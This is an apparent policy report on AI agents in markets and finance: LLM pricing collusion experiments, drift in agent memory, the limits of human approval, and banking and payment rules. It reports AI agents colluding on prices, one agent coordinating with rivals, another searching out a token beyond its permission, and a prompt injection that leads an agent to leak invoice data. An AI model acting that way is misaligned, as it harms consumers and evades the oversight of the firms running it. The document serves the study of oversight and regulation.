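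Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the same kind of market. Two firms each pay 1 to make a unit. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, firm 1 sells:

*q*₁ = 100 × e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

A firm that raises its price loses some customers to its rival, and others stop buying. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92.

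The formula shows why silence might be enough. At 1.92, each firm earns 33.75 per period. A firm that cuts its price to about 1.66 while the other stays put earns about 41. If the rival responds by charging the competitive price for ever after, both then earn 22.29. Let δ be the value to the firm today of one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping the high price pays if:

33.75 / (1 − δ) ≥ 41 + 22.29 × δ / (1 − δ)

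This holds when δ is at least about 0.39. A firm that sets prices every day values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so it needs very little patience, but it does need to expect its rival to react.

Fish and colleagues told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, price wars or whether the competitor was a computer. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Two versions of the instructions differed in only a few lines. One repeated that profit came first, and the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

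| Case | Average price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, instructions that mention undercutting | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-5.2, instructions that stress profit | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.75 |

GPT-4 agents completed 21 runs of 300 periods under each set of instructions, and the averages cover the last 50 periods. When the instructions stressed profit, the agents charged even more than the table shows and earned close to the monopoly profit. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, which charged less than GPT-4 often had but still well above the competitive level.

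The agents reacted mildly to each other. Under the instructions that stressed profit, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next period. Under the other instructions, the cut was about 0.2 cents. This is consistent with punishing a competitor, but such a small punishment would hardly deter one. The expectation of a price war may have mattered more than any actual price war.

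#### Long training and simple markets

Economists have doubted that such results generalize well to real markets. Q-learning needs a long and expensive period of practice, during which a competitor can exploit it. The markets in these experiments are also very simple.

The first objection mostly doesn't apply to language models, because they arrive already trained. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment reached high prices within 300 periods, which is less than a fortnight if prices change hourly. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that standard algorithms that learn only from their own profits needed between 100,000 periods (about 11 years with hourly prices) and 10 million periods to settle when they competed with each other.

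The objection about simple markets is stronger. Prices stayed high when Fish and colleagues added random demand, gave one firm a better product and paired agents with different instructions, but they acknowledge that their market leaves out many real complications. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied more of these complications, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

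| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
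| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience, data and type of algorithm brought prices down, but differences in model size did not, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. These findings don't really contradict those of Fish and colleagues, who mainly varied the wording of the instructions. Together, the two studies suggest that the risk is greatest where a few sellers use similar agents with similar data. That would include many local markets, but not the market for a popular product with dozens of online sellers.

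Bichler and colleagues tested a market where high prices should be even harder to sustain, because the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Standard learning algorithms mostly drove prices down to the competitive level, but language-model agents did so only in some set-ups. Two agents kept prices high when each saw the raw history of both firms' prices and set a price every period. Prices fell close to cost when the agents instead received summaries of their own results and chose a spread of prices every 25 periods.

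To find out why, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the raw history with a summary changed prices the most. The format in which the agent gave its price mattered much less. Each variation had only five runs, and results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. Even so, the same kind of model can produce high or low prices depending on the feedback a firm gives it. An auditor who reads only the instructions and the model's documentation would miss this.

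In one run, an agent competed against a firm that followed a fixed rule, raising its price one notch after any sale and lowering it after none. From the third period, the agent matched that firm's price exactly. The tie gave both firms some sales, so the rule-following firm raised its price again, and the agent followed. By period 21, both were charging the highest price allowed. This is only one run, but it shows that prices can climb this way even when the competitor follows a rule so simple that it can hardly agree to anything.

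Agents don't always keep their prices high against better opponents. An agent of the same design gave up its high price after about 200 periods against an algorithm that used the agent's price to work out what every alternative price would have earned. The algorithm had priced just below the agent and taken 71% of the profits.

There is also some evidence from real markets. According to Keppo and colleagues, Assad and colleagues found that algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This counters the complaint that algorithmic collusion exists only in simulations, and it is consistent with the finding that mixed markets are more competitive. But the study covered earlier pricing software, so it doesn't show what language-model agents do outside the laboratory.

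### What the law could reach in 2026

US prosecutors said in 2026 that cartels run through software are still cartels, including in a 14 May speech by Daniel Glad, the acting head of criminal enforcement in the Department of Justice's antitrust division. The department considers existing doctrine sufficient, according to Mondaq's *Collusion By Code*. Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code* reports that prosecutors must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors agreed to fix prices. Glad said software makes an agreement easier to prove in one respect, because it leaves logs, queries and timestamps.

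The department's best-known case of this kind concerned RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The government alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data and let its software coordinate their rents. Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026) traces the department's position to November 2023, when the department argued that knowingly pooling such data could be price-fixing even if the software only recommended a price. RealPage accepted a consent judgment in November 2025. Under the judgment, it may still train its model on competitors' combined lease data if the data are at least 12 months old and not broken down below the state level.

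The agents in the pricing experiments had no common supplier of prices and no private data from competitors, and they reacted to prices that any shopper could see. A firm using them would answer no to all of Glad's main questions, such as whether its system depends on competitors' confidential data. Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports the RealPage case. But they withheld past prices, which sellers often publish anyway, so a ban on sharing confidential data might not have the same effect.

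A 2025 California law protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy, according to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). The law makes it easier for plaintiffs to start a case, but they are still alleging a conspiracy. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission were also revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000.

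EU law is a little wider, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. But EU courts have long allowed firms to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, which fairly describes what the pricing agents do.

Existing rules are easier to apply to agents that can send messages. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs ran a simulated vending business in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents. The model later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). A court would have messages to read in such a case, but it would still have to decide whether a firm can make an agreement through software when none of its staff intended one.

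*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes instead that firms be required to certify an agent's behaviour before letting it make market decisions, since its written reasoning is unreliable evidence of collusion. Judging behaviour avoids the need to find an agreement. However, the findings of Bichler and colleagues suggest that a certificate would cover only the tested combination of agent, data and competitors. Asking the model about its behaviour is no substitute for testing it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no.

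### Why nothing triggers a new approval

Conventionally, a company re-approves a system after recording a change to the model, its instructions or a threshold. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how a language model's outputs can adapt through context and feedback while its parameters stay fixed. The company may therefore have no recorded change to trigger re-approval.

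Fish and colleagues measured how much a single note affects an agent's prices. They reset their pricing simulation to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, such as advice against drastic price drops, and erased its other notes. The model, the instructions and the market history stayed the same. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by almost the same amount. These effects are modest, but they come from one sentence in one period, and a real agent may read the same note for months.

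For the invoice agent, the sequence could look like this:

1. In March, the company tests the agent with no stored notes and approves it.
2. In April, a clerk confirms a supplier's new account by telephone. The agent stores a note that this supplier's changes of bank details are genuine.
3. In June, a thief sends new details in the supplier's name. The agent reads its note and asks the clerk to skip the call.
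4. In July, an auditor compares the agent with the approved version and finds the same model, instructions and permissions.

The auditor's comparison is correct, and it gives no reason to test the agent again. Ongoing monitoring might have caught the problem if the company had counted how often the agent asked for calls to be skipped. But a fall in the number of calls can also mean that the agent has learned to recognise genuine suppliers, which is what the company wanted the agent's memory for.

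Treating every new note as a change would restore the trigger, but if the agent stores one note for every 20 invoices, it makes 20 changes a day, far more than anyone could validate. Removing its memory is simpler but can make it worse at its job. In a separate single-seller experiment by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all 12 runs when it could keep its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when they erased the notes after each period.

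The company could instead rerun a fixed set of tests every week with the agent's current notes loaded. That would detect some gradual changes but would miss what the agent learns within a task. Testing the notes and the tools separately wouldn't be enough either. Eslami and Yu show that in physical control systems, gradual adaptation and switching between strategies can each be stable alone but unstable together. There is no comparable proof for an invoice agent, but a note that is harmless while the agent can only draft emails may cost the company money once the agent can also make payments.

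## Can a person approve each action?

If a company can't predict what an agent will do, it can have a person approve each action before the agent takes it. Suppose a company's agents take 1,200 actions an hour and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each. Reviewing an hour of the agents' work then takes six hours and 40 minutes, so the company needs seven reviewers working almost without a break.

Hiring seven reviewers helps only if the agents are working on many tasks at once. Within one task, an agent can't choose its next action until it has the result of the last one. If an agent that acts every three seconds has to wait another 20 seconds for each approval, it completes about 157 actions an hour instead of 1,200, however many reviewers are available.

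### One request without its history

Adding reviewers wouldn't give each one more information about the action they are approving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains a prompt injection, which leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

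Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
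| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

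Showing the history therefore helps, but it roughly doubles the time per decision. At 33 seconds each, 1,200 actions an hour would require 11 reviewers. If they did no better than these volunteers, they would still approve about a quarter of the harmful requests.

### Rare errors and automation bias

Half of the requests in that experiment were harmful, which would be an extraordinarily high rate for a working agent. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each will work for about five and a half hours between one harmful request and the next. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time and would rarely learn of the mistakes right away. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are this rare.

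Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to an automated system and check its output less carefully. It can lead them to miss a problem because the system gave no alert, or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines whether lawmakers had taken this into account, using 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining "meaningful".

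Green concluded that most research contradicted the assumption behind all three approaches, that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. US judges made the opposite error, often detaining defendants whom a risk-assessment algorithm had recommended for release. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore not be enough, because their main difficulty is working out which outputs are wrong. However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many of their algorithm's errors.

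These were input-output systems that gave a person one recommendation at a time. Human approval was therefore already weaker than many policies assumed before agents made it harder. Green also warned that a human-oversight rule can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to frontline staff. He wanted government agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

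In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

- One group approved or refused every action. They blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and took 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action.
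- For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the participant. This group saw all seven excessive actions and blocked 53.9% of them.
- A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and only about 40% of the excessive actions were blocked.

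The second and third groups had fewer requests to consider but didn't judge them any better, which suggests that cutting the number of requests isn't enough to improve scrutiny. However, 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people review requests after several hours. Some participants may also have wanted the actions they approved. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which wasn't part of the task but which many travellers would welcome. Yan also recruited some participants only for the third group, so assignment wasn't fully random.

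### What agent developers report

Developers of programming agents have far more data on approval, but they report it themselves and have products to sell. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approve 93% of the permission requests that Claude Code shows them. Anthropic describes this as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

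The 93% figure alone can't establish that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. A high approval rate isn't good evidence of trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would need to know how many of the approved requests were harmful.

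Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another self-reported study, found that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That can work for code edits, which a programmer can usually undo, but it works less well for payments, which may go through before anyone interrupts.

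*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched approval off, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do (some cases involved both). For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a script called setup.py is approving whatever code the script contains. Because the study looked only at reported failures, its counts don't show how often approval fails.

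*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also considers approval fatigue a core vulnerability. It says researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause this fatigue or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. For instance, a thief could send the invoice company dozens of trivial account corrections before the fraudulent one.

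Anthropic responded by letting a model approve most actions. In August 2026, it made this automatic mode the default for several paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* claims that the mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. The company based this claim on sessions from May and June that its safety system had already flagged, and it used a model to grade the harm in each. Since Anthropic chose both the sessions and the grader, the claim needs independent confirmation.

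In an earlier test, the automatic checker missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were in the test because an employee had refused them, so the test can't measure how often employees miss such actions. Anthropic warned against using the checker in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

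### What the authorities now say

Financial authorities have started to accept that people can't approve every action. The Standard reported that Julia Leung, chief executive of Hong Kong's SFC, called human review of every intermediate step unrealistic at the city's 2026 FinTech Week. The guidance the SFC is preparing for more autonomous systems would preserve human accountability and oversight throughout the workflow. HK01 reports that the SFC wants controls to be proportionate to a system's permissions and potential impact, and doesn't intend to require human approval of every output or action.

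*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had similar doubts and suggested that keeping overall human accountability was more important. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026), the Board also accepted in its June consultation that reviewing each decision doesn't scale, though it still recommended that humans approve large payments by agents.

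A manager can be accountable for the invoice agent without approving, or even seeing, any of its payments. Accountability gives the manager a reason to set sensible limits, but a payment to a thief will still go through unless those limits block it. Having a person approve every action remains practical for many UK firms, because most of their agents only recommend actions. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) clarifies that the Bank of England's survey found agents at 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full.

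### Approving fewer actions more carefully

Approval can still work well when reviewers get few requests and enough time for each. The Asian Banker describes a large bank whose agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud. The bank's systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day, too many to review one by one, so its analysts instead approve every new rule before it goes live. The bank reported that fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year. The result doesn't show how much the analysts' review contributed, but the review evidently didn't make the system unusable.

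*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human attention as a limited budget and finds that it is safest to have a person review only some actions. This finding comes from the model, not from tests on people. Suppose the riskiest 40 of 800 daily actions include 80% of the harmful ones. A reviewer who sees only those 40 might catch 90% of the harmful actions among them, or 72% of the total. If the same reviewer had to check all 800, they might catch only half of the harmful actions.

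Irreversible actions are the obvious ones to have a person approve, and there may be few of them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that only a tiny fraction of the agent actions in Anthropic's study were irreversible. Hong Kong's SFC already recommends "maker-checker" controls for high-impact actions, according to Mondaq's *Strengthening Cybersecurity Resilience In The Age Of AI*. Under these controls, one person or system prepares an action and another approves it.

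The request also has to describe what the action will do. Grigorev approved the "destroy" command that deleted his course platform because he believed it would remove only duplicates. A list of everything it was about to delete might have changed his mind. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should also show whether the user can recover from the action.

#### Two approval policies for the invoice agent

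Suppose that four of the company's 400 daily invoices come with new bank details. The agent makes 400 payments, sends 400 replies and edits four records, which is 804 outside changes a day. (The earlier figure of 1,200 assumed an edit for every invoice.)

Under the first policy, a clerk spends 20 seconds approving each change. Under the second, the clerk approves only the four edits and the 16 payments above £10,000. The clerk spends ten minutes on each edit, phoning the supplier on its old number, and three minutes on each of these payments, comparing it with the order and delivery records.

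Suppose in a typical month the agent receives one fraudulent change of bank details that would cost £18,400. It also tries to make one mistaken payment of £15,000 and eight of £600. A 20-second look catches 60% of the errors, about the same share as in Yan's first group. A three-minute check catches 90%, and a phone call catches 95%.

| | Approve everything | Approve only bank changes and large payments |
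|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 804 | 20 |
| Review time per day | 4 hours 28 minutes | 1 hour 28 minutes |
| Expected monthly loss from the fraudulent change | £7,360 | £920 |
| Expected monthly loss from the large mistake | £6,000 | £1,500 |
| Expected monthly loss from small mistakes | £1,920 | £4,800 |
| Total expected monthly loss | £15,280 | £7,220 |

The second policy takes a third of the time and roughly halves the loss, mainly because the clerk has time to ask someone who knows the answer. It does worse on small payments because nobody reviews them. The figures are illustrative, and a company with many small mistakes and few frauds could get the opposite result.

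The company could also keep the careful checks and add a 20-second look at the other 784 changes. That would prevent another £2,880 of losses a month and take about 91 hours, so each hour would save roughly £31, which might just cover the clerk's wages. But if the clerk became less attentive and caught only 20% of errors in these quick looks, each hour would save about £10. The clerk might also become less careful with the 20 requests that matter most.

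#### What selective approval leaves open

The second policy leaves 384 payments a day unreviewed, and each can be up to £10,000, so the company would still need a limit on the daily total.

The list of actions that need approval must also cover workarounds, such as creating a new supplier with the refused account. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that developers design agents to look for another path after a refusal. Sorting tools automatically isn't reliable enough to close these gaps. Yan had a model read tools' descriptions and label each tool by consequence, such as spending or deleting. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have stopped. But a company whose invoice agent has only 20 tools can label them by hand.

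Even with a short list, the company can't assume that its clerk stays alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotating reviewers between tasks, and barring anyone from approving output that benefits them. The invoice company could add one fake change of bank details a week to the 20 or so real ones, and block the account so that a mistaken approval loses no money. If the clerk caught all of the first 20 fakes, the company could be 95% confident that the clerk misses fewer than about 15% of fakes like these, though a real thief's request may be more convincing.

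## Which financial rules reach an agent, and which do not?

The invoice company can choose its own limits and approvals. A bank, a payment firm or a broker must also satisfy a regulator. Three sets of financial rules come close to covering the agents these firms use. US guidance on bank models excludes agents by name. Payment rules in Europe and the US cover what an agent buys, but their drafters assumed that a person would approve each purchase. Trading rules have applied for more than a decade to software that acts without a person, and they fit agents best.

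### US guidance on bank models

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Its definition of a model is close to the old one, except that the quantitative method must now be "complex". The definition excludes both simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

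The invoice fraud model still fits the definition of a model, and the invoice agent would have fit it poorly even without footnote 3. But a language model that estimates a borrower's chance of default produces a quantity, so an examiner could have argued that it met the definition. In footnote 3, the agencies rule out that argument by excluding generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving," from the guidance. Other kinds of AI are still covered.

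Suppose a bank's agent uses a conventional fraud model as one of its tools. The agent gets a fraud score of 0.82 for an invoice but pays it anyway, and the bank loses the money. Under SR 26-2, the bank should validate and monitor the fraud model, but the guidance doesn't cover the agent's decision to pay despite the score.

The agencies still expect a bank's own risk management and governance to determine suitable controls for any system outside the guidance, including agents. They don't specify what those controls should be, how often a bank should test them or who should do the testing.

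Even for ordinary models, SR 26-2 has little legal force. The agencies wrote that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", and that the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank that neglects its agent is therefore in a similar legal position to one that neglects its fraud model. Neither bank has broken the guidance, but either may have to defend its conduct as safe, which will be hard after a large loss.

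Some of the guidance would suit agents if it applied to them. The agencies recommend looking at risk across all of a bank's models, since several can fail together if they share data or assumptions. They also accept that a bank may need to use a model before validation is complete, and suggest limiting its use and watching it more closely in the meantime, as a bank would also need to do with an agent.

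An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, welcomed the exclusion because applying the old guidance rigidly to language models had slowed careful deployment. But it objected that the agencies had removed a framework without replacing it. It also noted that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being called guidance. Banks might therefore treat SR 26-2 as binding too, though the agencies' explicit promise not to criticise non-compliance makes that less likely. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks remain responsible for the risks of generative and agentic AI whether or not the guidance discusses them.

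### What examiners have asked since

Bank examiners kept asking about agents. By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. They also asked whether banks had "kill switches", which stop a system at once. CNA's sources said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management. Relying on that framework is slightly surprising two months after footnote 3, although many lending models are conventional and still fall under the guidance.

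The questions in October were more specific to agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that examiners asked what limits banks place on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, and whether they can trace an agent's decisions. Examiners also asked what stops an agent from exceeding its authority and how a bank would shut one down. Both news reports rely on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment on the October one. If the account is right, examiners were asking about nearly all the controls that SR 26-2 doesn't cover for agents.

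On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order issued the month before. The OCC judges an agent's risk mainly by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it, and less by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

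That simple agent would fall outside SR 26-2 even without footnote 3, because fixed rule-based software isn't a model. The April guidance therefore leaves out a system that the OCC considered potentially high-risk in November.

Law firms' summaries give more of the detail:

- The framework has four illustrative risk tiers, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The lowest is for systems under human control with no exposed customer or financial data, and the highest is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. A bank's version of the invoice agent would probably belong in the highest.
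- Payment agents and systems that release fraud holds may get closer attention, as Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports. Examiners may also consider whether an action is reversible.
- Testing at a single point in time may be insufficient when a system's behaviour changes through model updates, prompts or a third party's modifications, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The same reasoning would apply to an agent's stored notes.

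The OCC also suggests that a bank describe an agent's permitted use in terms the bank can test, and specify which actions need approval. Activity outside the permitted use may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). If the PocketOS agent had used the token it found to fix its credentials without deleting anything, an examiner could still have treated its search for a token as a control failure.

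The framework is not enforceable. Mayer Brown describes its language as largely permissive, covering what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Banks don't have to assess themselves against it, and it covers only institutions that the OCC supervises. A bank can use it to predict an examiner's questions, but not to learn which answers are good enough.

#### The promised request for information

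The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the April guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally, and on generative and agentic AI in particular. Agencies use such requests to collect views before deciding whether to make rules.

By early December, more than seven months later, there was no sign of the request. The FDIC did publish its own request, which mentions agentic AI, but it concerns the FDIC's examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. It includes no question about how banks should validate agents.

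### A payment code for one amount and one payee

Payment rules concern the action itself, so a firm can't avoid them by using a new kind of software. Suppose a customer in the EU tells an agent in March to keep the kitchen stocked for up to €80 a week. In June, the agent finds good coffee for €24 at an online shop the customer has never heard of.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication for most payments of this kind. The customer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the EU's technical standards also require what bankers call dynamic linking:

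1. The customer sees the amount and the payee.
2. The bank's system generates a code specific to both.
3. The bank accepts the code only for that amount and that payee.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

A bank can do this with a secret key, *k*, stored in the customer's phone. If *m* is the amount and *p* the payee, the phone calculates a code:

*c* = *F*(*k*, *m*, *p*)

The bank repeats the calculation and compares the results. A thief who intercepts the code for a €24 payment to the coffee shop can't use it to send €2,400 elsewhere, because the bank would calculate a different code for the new amount and payee.

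The problem for the agent is that *m* and *p* for the June purchase didn't exist when the customer gave the instruction in March. The customer could approve each purchase as it comes up, but then the agent is only recommending groceries. The customer could instead give the agent the key. The formula would still work, but the code would show only that the agent had approved the coffee. Customers have a duty to keep their security credentials safe, so sharing the key could also count against them in a dispute.

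Banks may skip the code in some cases, and these exemptions give an agent limited room to act:

| Exemption | Condition | Use to the grocery agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee | The customer has put the shop on a list held by the bank | Works only for shops on the list |
| Recurring payment | The amount and payee stay the same each time | Suits a fixed weekly delivery but not changing orders |
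| Small payment | At most €30 each, until the payments reach €100 in total or five in a row | Covers the coffee, but can run out in the second week |
| Low-risk payment | The payment firm has a low fraud rate, and the payment is no more than €500 | Works if the firm judges the purchase to be low-risk |

The standards also allow one code for a batch of payments, provided that the code is specific to the total and to the listed payees. This is close to what an agent needs, but it requires the payees to be known in advance. An accounts department can list its payees on payday. A shopping agent is useful partly because it can choose the shops later, so the user can't list them when approving the payments.

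The small-payment exemption is a history-aware check because the bank has to track what the customer has spent since the last code. European payment law can therefore accommodate a limit on a running total, but it doesn't let the customer choose a higher limit and assign it to an agent.

#### Consent to a series

The rules on consent are more flexible than those on authentication. Under both the EU directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a customer can consent to a single payment or a series of payments. The March instruction might therefore count as consent to the coffee purchase in June, even though no authentication code from March could cover it.

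But if the agent spends €70 on wine, whether the customer consented depends on the instructions they gave it, which the bank hasn't seen. If the payment turns out to be unauthorised and the bank didn't require strong authentication, the bank generally bears the loss unless the customer acted fraudulently. A cautious bank would therefore insist on a code for any purchase that looks as if an agent made it.

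Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the same problem at a European Central Bank conference in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that regulators and industry still have to settle how users give agents consent, "especially for multiple transactions", and who pays for mistakes and fraud. She added that consumers have so far mostly used agents for recommendations and still complete purchases themselves, so the grocery agent is more a test case for the law than a description of how most people shop.

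Fraud makes liability harder to assign. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. If a fraudster deceives only the agent, it is less clear that this counts as tricking the consumer. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a London think tank, asks who should bear that loss and argues that regulation hasn't caught up.

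The company with the invoice agent faces a different gap. The EU standards let banks skip strong authentication for business customers that use dedicated corporate payment systems, if the regulator is satisfied that those systems are equally secure. An agent connected to one might pay hundreds of suppliers without having to provide a code, which would leave the company's own limits as the main protection.

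#### The UK's plans

The UK government has already decided to remove the strong authentication requirements from its payment regulations. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) will write rules that focus more on outcomes, according to Mondaq's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). The Treasury also ran a wider consultation, from 14 July to 6 October 2026, on how authentication, consent and liability should adapt to payments by agents.

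Removing the old requirements would let a customer authorise an agent once for many purchases. It wouldn't settle what the customer must specify when doing so, or who pays when the agent buys the wine. Mondaq's *To Modernity And Beyond!* (2026) reports that the Treasury aimed to respond by the end of 2026 and to have the new regime in force by the end of 2028, and calls both dates optimistic.

The FCA is also working on agents directly. In October it announced plans for a framework on agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November it published guidance for firms that develop or deploy agents. Albu reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments,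 rather than only give information. Some products may need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later.

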